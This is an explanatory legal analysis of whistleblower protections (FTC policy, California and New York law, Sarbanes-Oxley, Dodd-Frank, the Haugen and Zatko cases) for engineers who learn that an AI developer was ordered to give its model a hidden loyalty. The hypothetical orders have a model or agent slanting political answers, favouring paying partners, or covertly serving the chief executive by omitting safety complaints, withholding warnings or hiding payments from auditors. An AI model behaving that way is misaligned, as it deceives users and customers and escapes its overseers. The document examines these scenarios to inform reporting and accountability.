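The FTC has since applied the deception test to AI answers unrelated to advertising. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the agency to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" of AI models. In response, the FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on July 7, 2026. Comments closed on July 31.

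The FTC's main target was Colorado's AI law, which it thinks could push developers to slant answers to avoid liability for discrimination. The FTC (2026) announced the proposal as a response to "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", but the reasoning applies much more widely. The agency argues that AI companies market their systems as giving the best answer they can, so users reasonably expect that, and a company that secretly trains its system towards some other objective is likely to be deceiving them. One of its examples, a company "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions, is close to a definition of a hidden loyalty to a cause.

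Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) notes that the analysis would be the same whether the steering is meant to make a profit, shape public opinion or comply with a state law. The commercial and political orders would therefore be treated the same way. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* lists changes made under political or public pressure as another of the proposal's examples.

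The political order could meet the materiality test even though a vote isn't a purchase, because the relevant product is the chatbot. The FTC argues that people rely on a company's claims about its system when they choose which one to use or pay for. A subscriber who learned that the assistant was quietly campaigning for the other party might well cancel.

In the FTC's view, ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, don't violate section 5, although a company could still deceive people about how often they happen. The agency is concerned with design decisions. The engineer received the instruction and can describe the decision, but the evaluator has a harder case because the skewed results might come from an accident of training.

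The proposal is less solid than it looks. It is guidance about how the FTC would apply an old statute, so it creates no new legal duty. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes that it names no company and draws no clear line between prohibited steering and the routine safety training that nearly every developer does. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed, of the technology-policy think tank TechFreedom, argues that the evidence for surreptitious training is thin and that the FTC relied on a single news story about one employee's remarks. He suggests that the agency use its power to demand information from companies before it finalises anything. An engineer who had received one of the three orders could supply the missing evidence.

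The FTC's completed AI cases also concern a simpler kind of falsehood, specific claims that could be tested. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against IntelliVision for claiming without adequate evidence that its facial-recognition software had no racial or gender bias. One state inquiry came closer to the case of an order to slant a model's political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that presenting such answers as neutral fact might break the state's consumer protection law. His inquiry began with answers he disliked, and there was no evidence that anyone had ordered them.

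Sayyed also complains that the FTC's examples are all politically one-sided. An agency that worries mainly about "left-wing ideology" may be slow to pursue a chief executive who favours a right-wing candidate, and a later commission could have the opposite blind spot. The company would also argue that free speech protects its model's political answers.

These objections matter much more to the FTC than to a whistleblower. The FTC must prove deception to win a case, but an employee who reports under section 1102.5 needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. A federal regulator's published view that very similar conduct is illegal is good evidence of reasonable cause, even if a court later rejects that view. The proposal helps an employee less if they refuse the work without reporting it, because under *Nejadian* the conduct must actually be illegal.

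### If the company never promised neutrality

The deception theory depends on what users expect, and a cautious company might have promised them very little. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) reviewed the terms of six AI providers in its comments on the proposal. OpenAI warns that "accuracy will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users not to rely on answers without checking them independently. ICLE found no promise of perfect accuracy or complete ideological neutrality in any of the policies, and concluded that the FTC may have no viable case.

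Sayyed reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the advertising. The FTC cites slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed regards much of this language as puffery, vague boasting that consumers don't take literally and the law therefore ignores. If an advertisement only implies a claim, and the claim isn't reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey, that people understood it that way. It would need separate evidence for each company.

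The FTC's main evidence is a figure that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed objects that this figure measures how much people rely on the answers, not what they think the developer trained the model to do. People could rely just as heavily on an assistant they knew was balancing accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC itself accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this.

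The objection about evidence is stronger than the one about disclaimers. A user warned that the assistant makes mistakes has no reason to expect those mistakes to consistently favour one hotel chain or one candidate, and none of the warnings ICLE quotes mentions hidden favouritism. ICLE accepts that terms of service can't always cure a deceptive claim or omission. Sayyed, who criticises most of the proposal, agrees with the FTC that a disclaimer buried in the terms isn't adequate.

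Without a promise of neutrality, the commercial order is still the easiest to attack, because the rules on paid recommendations never required such a promise from the person recommending. The case against the political order weakens most, because someone has to show that reasonable users expect a chatbot not to favour a candidate. That is probably true, but the engineer is unlikely to have a survey to prove it. The FTC's 1983 policy sometimes allows the agency to presume what consumers believe when a company has left something out, and sometimes requires proof. According to the Stanford analysis, a company can now argue that consumers have no specific expectation about a system's internal objectives, but the proposal would make the company responsible for dispelling that expectation with a clear disclosure.

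The FTC's theory would cover the control order even on the critics' view. Sayyed would limit the theory to verifiable facts, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. An agent told to list every safety complaint that silently leaves one out fails that kind of test, and nobody has to decide what a neutral answer would have been. The customer is often a business or a public agency rather than a household, so the company might dispute that section 5 applies, but section 1102.5 covers reports about any statute. If the agent altered or copied a customer's files against the customer's instructions, the engineer might also point to computer-crime laws, which depend on permission rather than consumer expectations.

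An express promise, such as OpenAI's published rule against steering users, strengthens every version of the case because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The company could still reply that few customers have read the rule. But the same secret order is more clearly deceptive at a company that has published good principles than at one that has published none, so a cynical company has some reason to promise less.

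A company can also avoid the problem by telling users plainly that its assistant favours its partners. The FTC would require the disclosure to be clear and conspicuous, and more prominent the further the system departs from what people expect. Such a disclosure would end both the deception and the hidden loyalty, because users would know about the preference.

### Taking the report to the FTC

The engineer may think first of the FTC, the agency that has described the problem most directly. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a March report by the Government Accountability Office, compares how four federal agencies treat people who bring them information. The FTC accepts anonymous tips and generally keeps the names of other tipsters confidential, but it has no legal authority to protect any of them from retaliation or pay them a reward.

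No other federal body handles retaliation complaints from people who report to the FTC. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal laws, including ones that protect people who report to the tax and securities authorities, but GAO found that OSHA has no authority to take complaints from people punished for going to the FTC. The FTC Whistleblower Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, would protect them.

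Confidentiality protects tipsters less in this situation than in most. FTC officials told GAO they warn tipsters that their names and the text of their complaints may be disclosed in some enforcement proceedings. The agency usually asks the court to let only the company's outside lawyers see such material. But if the chief executive told only six people to manipulate the model, a complaint that describes the order narrows the search to those six, even if it leaves out the tipster's name.

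Contracts can also discourage people from reporting. In 2023 FTC staff wrote that confidentiality agreements which impede the agency's investigations are contrary to public policy and unenforceable, but GAO lists no FTC action against such agreements. Specialists GAO interviewed said that broadly worded agreements deter employees who don't know that a court probably wouldn't enforce them. Some also said that the cost of legal advice deters people. California lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins under section 1102.5, but the award comes long after the first legal bill.

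State law gives the Californian engineer a remedy for retaliation. The FTC is a government agency and the FTC Act is a federal statute, so section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a suspected breach of section 5 of the Act to the agency. A colleague in a state without a comparable law could make the same report and have no protection. The engineer could also write to California's attorney general, who enforces the state's consumer laws.

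### New York and the outside evaluator

New York's Labor Law section 740 covers more people and more subjects than California's general law. Since January 2022 it has protected workers who report an activity that they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The law also protects workers who refuse to take part in such an activity.

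Unlike SB 53, the New York law sets no minimum number of victims, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. This makes the control order much easier to report. If a New York engineer learned that an emergency agency's AI agent would withhold warnings about the chief executive's chemical plant, the engineer could base a report on the danger to a single shift of workers there. To report the political order, the engineer would still need to point to a broken law, such as New York's ban on deceptive business practices.

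Section 740 also protects former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors and have no employees of their own. A freelance evaluator who works from New York and tests models for a Californian developer would have a reasonable claim, though the company might dispute which state's law applies. Workers have two years to sue. Those who win can get their jobs back with lost pay, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton.

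California may protect the evaluator more than section 1102.5 suggests. The state's Labor Code presumes that a person who does paid work is an employee unless the hiring company proves three things, one of which is that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models looks like part of an AI developer's usual business, so an individual evaluator might legally be an employee even if the contract says otherwise. The presumption has many exceptions, including one for genuine businesses that serve other businesses, which would probably cover an evaluator with several clients. Section 1102.5 also counts some companies that obtain workers through a labour contractor as employers, so an evaluator who works at the developer through a staffing agency may have a claim against the developer too.

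An evaluator employed by an independent testing firm is in the worst position. The firm can't lawfully fire the evaluator for a protected report, but the developer isn't the evaluator's employer and can stop hiring the firm. Neither state's law clearly prevents that, and a testing firm that depends on a few large developers has a reason to discourage its staff from reporting one of them.

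## Securities law and the SEC

Federal securities law covers some people whom the state statutes miss, including the staff of a testing firm that works for a listed developer. But it protects engineers and evaluators only if they report fraud, usually on investors, whereas a hidden loyalty mainly deceives users. The two relevant statutes are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, which both concern the work of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates shares and other investments.

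### Fraud reports under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. Its section 806, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, including those listed on American stock exchanges. These companies may not retaliate against an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule or any federal law against defrauding shareholders.

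The report can go to a supervisor, someone at the company with power to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An engineer who tells only a journalist doesn't qualify.

An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, where OSHA handles these cases. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No employment contract can waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. Luskin complained that SB 53 fails to prevent forced arbitration.

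The Supreme Court's decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) concerned an order much like the three test orders. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank's customers, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and gave his own views. He said trading desk leaders pressed him to skew the reports in favour of their business. He told his supervisor, and UBS later fired him. A jury found for him, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because he hadn't proved that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he didn't have to, because section 806 uses the same two-step burden of proof as SB 53. In 2025 the appeal court set aside the verdict again, over one phrase in the jury instructions, so even a worker who wins at the Supreme Court can wait many years for any money.

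In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The two plaintiffs worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but had no employees of their own who could have reported fraud. An evaluator employed by a testing firm would therefore have a claim if the firm dismissed them for reporting fraud at the publicly traded developer that hired it.

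The claim against the developer is less certain. The statute concerns retaliation in "the terms and conditions of employment", and a developer that stops hiring the firm hasn't changed the evaluator's terms. The evaluator's case would be stronger if the developer had pressed the firm to dismiss them, because the Labor Department's regulations count as an employee anyone whose employment a covered company could affect. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of a bill before Congress, note that evaluation organisations often test models under a partnership with the developer rather than a paid contract. A court might not regard such an organisation as a contractor.

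### Dodd-Frank and reports to the SEC

Dodd-Frank offers whistleblowers more money and more time to file a claim than Sarbanes-Oxley, but it protects fewer reports. It defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, lost his job after reporting suspected violations to senior management. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he wasn't a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank because he hadn't reported to the SEC. He had also missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley, so neither law protected him.

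| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies that report to the SEC, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Any employer |
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC |
| Deadline for a claim | 180 days | Six years, or three from learning the key facts |
| Where the claim starts | Labor Department | Federal court |
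| Lost pay | Full amount, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Forced arbitration | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Reward | None | 10 to 30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million |

Federal appeals courts have let employers send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration, because Congress put the ban on forced arbitration in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and did not repeat it in Dodd-Frank's own retaliation provision.

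An engineer at a listed company should probably report both internally and to the SEC. The Supreme Court explained in *Digital Realty* that an employee who has done both is protected even if the company retaliates because of the internal report and doesn't know about the SEC report. This protection depends on Sarbanes-Oxley covering the internal report, which it generally doesn't at a private company. An engineer at a private company would have to show that the employer retaliated because of the SEC report, so a manager who retaliates without knowing about that report may escape liability.

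The SEC pays a reward when information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. It reported paying nearly $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year, a record, and about $255 million to 47 people in 2024. The information must be original, but it can come from the whistleblower's own analysis as well as from direct knowledge, so the evaluator can submit a statistical pattern that the SEC doesn't have. The engineer who carried out the order could also receive an award, unless they are convicted of a related crime.

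The award money matters because a lawsuit can't repair all the harm a whistleblower may suffer in a small field. A specialist told GAO that blacklisting, which keeps someone from working anywhere in their field, does more harm than retaliation by one employer. A post-training engineer has perhaps a dozen comparable employers, and their executives know each other. But the SEC pays an award only if it wins, and a report that turns out to involve no securities violation earns nothing.

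The SEC protects a whistleblower's identity better than the FTC does. A whistleblower can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, but must identify themselves before receiving an award. The SEC may not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal the whistleblower's identity until it has to give that information to a defendant in a public proceeding. According to GAO, the SEC can investigate retaliation but doesn't provide relief to the victim, so the engineer would still have to sue for back pay.

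### Contracts that discourage reports

Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has also barred anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The main exception concerns lawyers' confidential dealings with their clients. If an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may also speak with that employee without asking the company's lawyers.

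"No person" includes private companies. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. For three years Monolith had required certain departing employees to give up any whistleblower award. *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that Monolith had 236 employees and that its agreements contained seemingly standard wording preserving the right to report. Taking away the award was still enough to break the rule. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The rule also covers agreements with people who aren't employees. The law firm Proskauer describes a 2021 ruling against Collectors Coffee, an online auction company for sports memorabilia, and its chief executive, who had made investors sign agreements not to talk to the SEC and then tried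 to enforce them.

The rule has critics. *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, a commentary by the law firm Allen Matkins, considers whether Congress gave the agency power to adopt it and identifies one federal court in New York that rejected such a challenge. A more practical weakness is that the engineer can't enforce the rule; only the SEC can, and a penalty the size of Monolith's would be negligible for a leading AI developer. In July 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate the company's agreements. William Saunders described departing employees who stood to lose equity if they criticised OpenAI. Under the rule, they would still have had a right to talk to the SEC, whatever they had signed, but it gives them no such right to talk to the FTC or the press.

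### Which AI developers the laws cover

Several leading AI developers have been part of listed companies for years. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon train their own models. Two more joined them in 2026. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, began trading on Nasdaq in June after raising about $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*). Anthropic filed its public registration statement, known as an S-1, on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026), and raised $81.3 billion in November, more than SpaceX (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

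OpenAI is still private. On June 8, it submitted confidential paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman, the chief executive, said in September that the company wouldn't list in 2026 because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment".

An engineer at xAI has a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley because section 806 now covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in a listed parent's accounts. Congress extended the section to these subsidiaries in 2010. Gitau and colleagues report that by then the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the section, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary.

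Anthropic's staff gained the same protection when the company's registration took effect. Filing the S-1 in October wasn't enough, because section 806 requires registered securities or a duty to file reports. An employee who told a manager in September that investors were being misled, and was dismissed the next day, would have had no ordinary claim under the section. If the dismissal came after the listing, the employee could argue that the section applies even though the report came earlier, because it restricts what a listed company does.

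Listing changes less for people who work in California, because section 1102.5 already protects reports of securities fraud at private companies. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who reports investor fraud to a superior is therefore reasonably well protected. Listing matters more to a colleague in a state with weak protection, who would otherwise have to report to the SEC to be protected.

A private developer's staff may also have a claim through the developer's customers. If OpenAI supplies an agent to a listed company, OpenAI is arguably that company's contractor, and *Lawson* protects contractors' employees. If the control order led an agent in the customer's accounts department to hide payments from the auditors, the engineer could report that as a fraud on the customer's shareholders. Lower courts have been wary of applying *Lawson* to every supplier, so this argument would probably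 fail unless the fraud involved the developer's work for the listed company.

### When a hidden loyalty misleads investors

Private companies can defraud investors too. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines were completing by hand. A company or its executives violate Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general fraud rule, if they knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement about a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving something out violates this part of the rule only if it makes the company's statements misleading.

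So the engineer has to find a statement that the secret order made untrue. AI companies make many statements, but most are vague. Anthropic says it works to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" and describes itself as a public benefit corporation dedicated to mitigating AI's risks. If such a company had secretly trained its model to disobey users in favour of its chief executive, "steerable" would describe the product poorly, but a court would probably still regard the phrase as an aspiration. Goldman Sachs told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" while, its shareholders alleged, it was betting against some of those clients. In 2023 an appeal court refused to let the shareholders sue as a class, because the assurances were too generic to have kept the share price up.

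Specific statements carry more legal risk for the company, even outside a securities filing. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over a security page on its website that described its password and access controls. In 2024 a judge let the fraud claim over that page proceed but dismissed claims over press releases and blog posts as puffery. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and may not bring a similar one today, but the ruling can still help an engineer judge which statements might support a fraud claim. A published promise that two people approve every training run, or that no partner can pay to influence an answer, would resemble the SolarWinds security page, while a claim to be "trustworthy" would be closer to puffery.

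A warning can also mislead investors if the risk it describes has already occurred. In 2023 a federal appeal court, whose rulings bind the federal trial courts in California, let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that someone *could* misuse users' data when the company allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. Offering documents for AI companies contain many warnings about what could happen. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 warns of legal obligations, security failures and liabilities from autonomous agents, and says that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with the agents. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) notes a further warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. If a company gave investors warnings like these after issuing the control order, it would be describing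 as a possibility something its chief executive had already arranged.

### Testing the three orders

The control order is the strongest basis for a securities fraud claim. It harms the company's own investors, since the model would serve the chief executive even when that hurt the company. It also threatens the main reason to buy the shares. Franzen describes Anthropic's plan as millions of autonomous collaborators that carry out assignments lasting weeks. Few businesses would give such work to an agent that obeyed somebody else, so a reasonable investor in any company with a similar plan would want to know about such an order. If the model also sent business to a firm the chief executive owned, the company might have to disclose the arrangement under the SEC's rules on dealings with insiders.

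Whether an order to slant a model politically violates securities law depends more on what the company has said. If a developer has told investors its models are politically neutral, the order contradicts that statement, and the developer could lose customers if the slant were exposed. It could also lose its federal contracts, because an executive order has required US agencies since July 2025 to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. If those contracts are a small part of revenue and the company has never promised neutrality to anyone, there is very little basis for a securities claim.

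The commercial order is the hardest to present as a fraud on investors, although it was the easiest to present as a deception of consumers. The company would argue that partners really paid, that its accounts record the payments correctly, and that a bias that raises revenue benefits shareholders. The amounts may also be small. Accountants often start by asking whether an error exceeds 5%. Franzen gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, so 5% would be about $815 million, while a scheme that brought in $50 million would be 0.3%.

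The argument is sound if the scheme is small and the company has said nothing about it, but it weakens once executives explain their growth. A company tells investors a half-truth if it says its shopping revenue rose because users trust its recommendations, when it rose because the model was promoting partners. Investors also care whether revenue will last, and this revenue could disappear, along with some of the users, when the scheme becomes public. The SEC's staff have warned since 1999 that a misstatement below 5% can still be material, for example if it conceals an unlawful transaction.

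Section 806 may protect the engineer even if no investors were deceived, because it lists wire fraud separately from shareholder fraud. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, so the victims could be shoppers. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud conviction of a contractor who had lied to win painting work on bridges and then done the work properly. A customer who is satisfied with the partner's hotel may therefore still be a victim if a material falsehood led them to book it. Some courts have required a report under section 806 to concern shareholders even when it alleges wire fraud, though the Labor Department's review board rejected that reading in 2011. Dodd-Frank would not protect a report of wire fraud against shoppers alone, because the report must concern the securities laws.

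Whichever route they take, the engineer only needs to reasonably believe that the conduct is fraud. That belief is much easier to defend if the report quotes what the company told investors and compares it with the order. Frances Haugen of Facebook and Peiter Zatko of Twitter structured their SEC complaints in roughly this way.

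## Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked on political misinformation, then on counter-espionage. Before leaving in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Much of the material was research that Facebook staff had written and posted on the company's internal network, where many colleagues could read it.

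Haugen later told senators that she had known of nobody who could consider her concerns independently. In written answers printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the record of her hearing, she said that a bus driver or hospital worker would find a number to call on the break-room wall, but social media workers had no such number. She doubted that Facebook's staff would have trusted an internal one.

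### Eight complaints to the SEC

Lawyers from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid used the documents to file at least eight complaints with the SEC. In each one, they compared something Facebook had told investors, Congress or the public with internal records that contradicted it. For instance, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress he didn't believe the platform harmed children, but the company's researchers had found that 17% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made eating problems worse. Facebook replied that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, girls who were struggling said Instagram made things better rather than worse.

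The complaint about Facebook's ranking algorithm comes closest to covert manipulation. In 2018 the company began showing people posts that drew comments, reshares and likes ahead of others. It called these "meaningful social interactions" and told investors that the change put friends and family first and limited divisive content. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, Haugen's lawyers cited internal research against this claim. Facebook's staff had found that the new ranking made outrage and misinformation more likely to spread. A Polish political party told the company that it had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80% to keep its audience. Staff projected that dropping the new measure would cut misinformation by 30 to 50%, but the company kept the measure.

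Users couldn't have discovered any of this from their own feeds, just as users of an AI model couldn't discover a hidden loyalty from their own conversations. But nobody at Facebook seems to have set out to make politics angrier. The company wanted more activity, and anger produced it. With the political order, the slant would be the purpose. That is worse conduct, but the whistleblower would have more to prove.

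Another of Haugen's complaints concerned something closer to a hidden loyalty to certain users. Facebook said it enforced its rules against everyone, but a programme called XCheck shielded many prominent users from enforcement, and the company reviewed less than 10% of the content XCheck covered. Facebook said XCheck was an extra step to help it judge difficult content accurately. Haugen's lawyers didn't need to explain how XCheck harmed users, because Facebook had promised equal treatment and made undisclosed exceptions.

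They did have to explain why investors would care, and in the complaint about teenagers they gave three reasons: users might leave, some investors would refuse on ethical grounds to hold the shares, and regulators might become stricter. An engineer could give the same reasons in a complaint about any of the test orders.

Haugen's documents didn't settle every point. Facebook claimed that it proactively removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified, while internal records put removals at 3 to 5% of all hate speech. Both figures could be true, and Just Security notes that they are hard to compare because executives and researchers framed them differently. A company accused of slanting its model could likewise reply that its neutrality tests and the engineer's training examples measure different things.

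### What protected Haugen

Haugen's lawyers filed with the SEC and gave documents to Congress. She also worked with the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing its "Facebook Files" on September 13, 2021. She revealed her name on *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

Haugen's lawyer, John Tye, told *60 Minutes* that the Dodd-Frank Act protected her from lawsuits. That claim is strongest for what she gave the SEC. Neither Dodd-Frank nor Sarbanes-Oxley clearly covers giving documents to a newspaper, and Facebook could have sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, but it never did. Days before the broadcast, Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, had told senators that the company wouldn't retaliate against the whistleblower for coming to the Senate. That promise didn't cover giving documents to the newspaper. A lawsuit that autumn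 would also have brought Facebook very bad publicity, so its decision not to sue is weak evidence about whether the law protected her.

Haugen had left by choice, so she had no dismissal to challenge either. No court decided how far the two acts protected her. She told senators she was thankful for both, but worried that former employees didn't know about them. She also worried that staff of private companies seemed to have no protection, though Dodd-Frank gives those staff some.

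### Lawsuits after Haugen's disclosures

The SEC told *60 Minutes* that it doesn't comment on possible investigations. Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints in February 2022 (Popovich, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*, 2022). No SEC case against the company, now called Meta, appears to have followed.

Investors got further on their own. They began a class action in November 2021, and their complaint drew largely on Haugen's information, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*. A judge let most of the suit proceed in September 2024, according to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation* by BLB&G, the shareholders' law firm. More than a year later, the investors were still asking the court to let them sue as a class, according to MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class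 in Meta securities case* (2025).

Meta paid far more under state consumer law. A group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, after the press reports on its internal research, and sued in 2023. Meta asked the judge to reject their deception claims before trial. It argued that social media addiction isn't a recognised diagnosis, and that some of its statements were opinion and others puffery. The judge compared Meta's public denials with its internal documents in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The head of Instagram had told Congress he didn't believe research suggested that its products were addictive, while an internal presentation from 2019 included the words "addiction is common on IG". The judge held that a jury could reasonably find the denials untrue,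 whether or not social media addiction is a recognised diagnosis.

Meta settled with the states in August 2026, two months after that ruling. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years and up to $17.1 billion in all, according to MLex (2026). The judge quickly approved the deal.

Haugen was responsible for only part of this. The states obtained internal documents themselves during the lawsuit, some written after she had left. But her disclosures had made public that such research existed, which investigators need to know before they can ask for it. Securities law protected Haugen because she reported deception of investors, whereas Meta made the largest payment, to the states, over claims under other laws that it had harmed and misled users.

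### Zatko's dismissal and settlement

Twitter hired Zatko, a respected hacker known as Mudge, as its head of security in November 2020, a few months after a teenager and his accomplices hijacked the accounts of Barack Obama and other celebrities. Zatko says he objected to misleading information about security that executives had given a board committee. Twitter dismissed him in January 2022, citing ineffective leadership and poor performance.

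Zatko's dismissal could have been a good test of Sarbanes-Oxley. He complained to his superiors at a listed company that its directors were being misled, the company dismissed him within weeks, and the two sides disagreed about why. Dodd-Frank wouldn't have helped him challenge the dismissal, because he hadn't yet gone to the SEC. Paul Somers couldn't use Dodd-Frank in *Digital Realty* for the same reason.

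Twitter and Zatko settled in June 2022, so no court heard the case. Twitter reportedly agreed to pay him about $7 million for lost compensation. He agreed not to speak publicly about his time there or disparage the company, but he could still testify to Congress and file whistleblower complaints with the government. Rule 21F-17 already barred Twitter from stopping him talking to the SEC, so the exception mattered mainly for Congress and the FTC.

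### The disclosure and Twitter's FTC order

In July, shortly after the settlement, Zatko's lawyers sent an 84-page disclosure to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. Whistleblower Aid, which also represented him, headed the letter "Protected Disclosures" and put breaches of the FTC Act first. Zatko's protection came from reporting to the SEC rather than the FTC, because the SEC report let him invoke Dodd-Frank if Twitter later retaliated.

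The FTC still mattered because Twitter was already under one of its orders. A 2011 settlement over earlier hacks barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about how well it protected their private information, according to The Trusted Professional's *Twitter's Former Security Chief Files Whistleblower Complaint*. The settlement also required Twitter to run a comprehensive security programme for ten years and have an independent auditor assess it every other year, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Zatko alleged that Twitter had broken these terms by falsely claiming to have a sound security plan.

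A report is more useful to the FTC when the company is already under an order. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice under section 5, but it can seek large penalties for breaking an order. In May 2022, two months before Zatko's disclosure, Twitter had agreed to pay $150 million for breaking the same order by using phone numbers collected for security to target advertisements. Because the order already covered Twitter's security, Zatko could compare what he had seen with its terms.

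Zatko's allegations reached the public through Congress, where a Democratic aide gave his disclosure to CNN (CNN, 2022). Twitter called the account "a false narrative" and the timing opportunistic, since Elon Musk was then trying to withdraw from his agreement to buy the company. Zatko testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 13. Musk added the allegations to his court case but completed the purchase in October.

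Zatko's disclosure led to even less enforcement than Haugen's. The FTC continued to investigate whether Twitter was obeying its order, and in November 2023 a federal judge refused the company's request to end the order. Twitter appears to have faced no penalty over his allegations. Zatko did reasonably well, and the federal cybersecurity agency hired him in 2023.

### The Meta whistleblowers of 2025

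Companies have since responded to whistleblowers more quietly than by suing them in open court. Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, published her memoir *Careless People* on March 11, 2025. The next day Meta won an emergency ruling from an arbitrator, a private judge who replaces a court when a contract requires it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the arbitrator temporarily stopped her from promoting the book because Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". Meta calls the book false and defamatory.

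The case rests on her promise, in a 2017 severance agreement, not to disparage the company. Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach, plus other damages and the proceeds of the book, according to PPC Land. It also reports her allegation that Meta sent notice of the hearing to an email address she hadn't used for years. In March 2026 Meta asked the arbitrator for further sanctions of $1,500 per violation.

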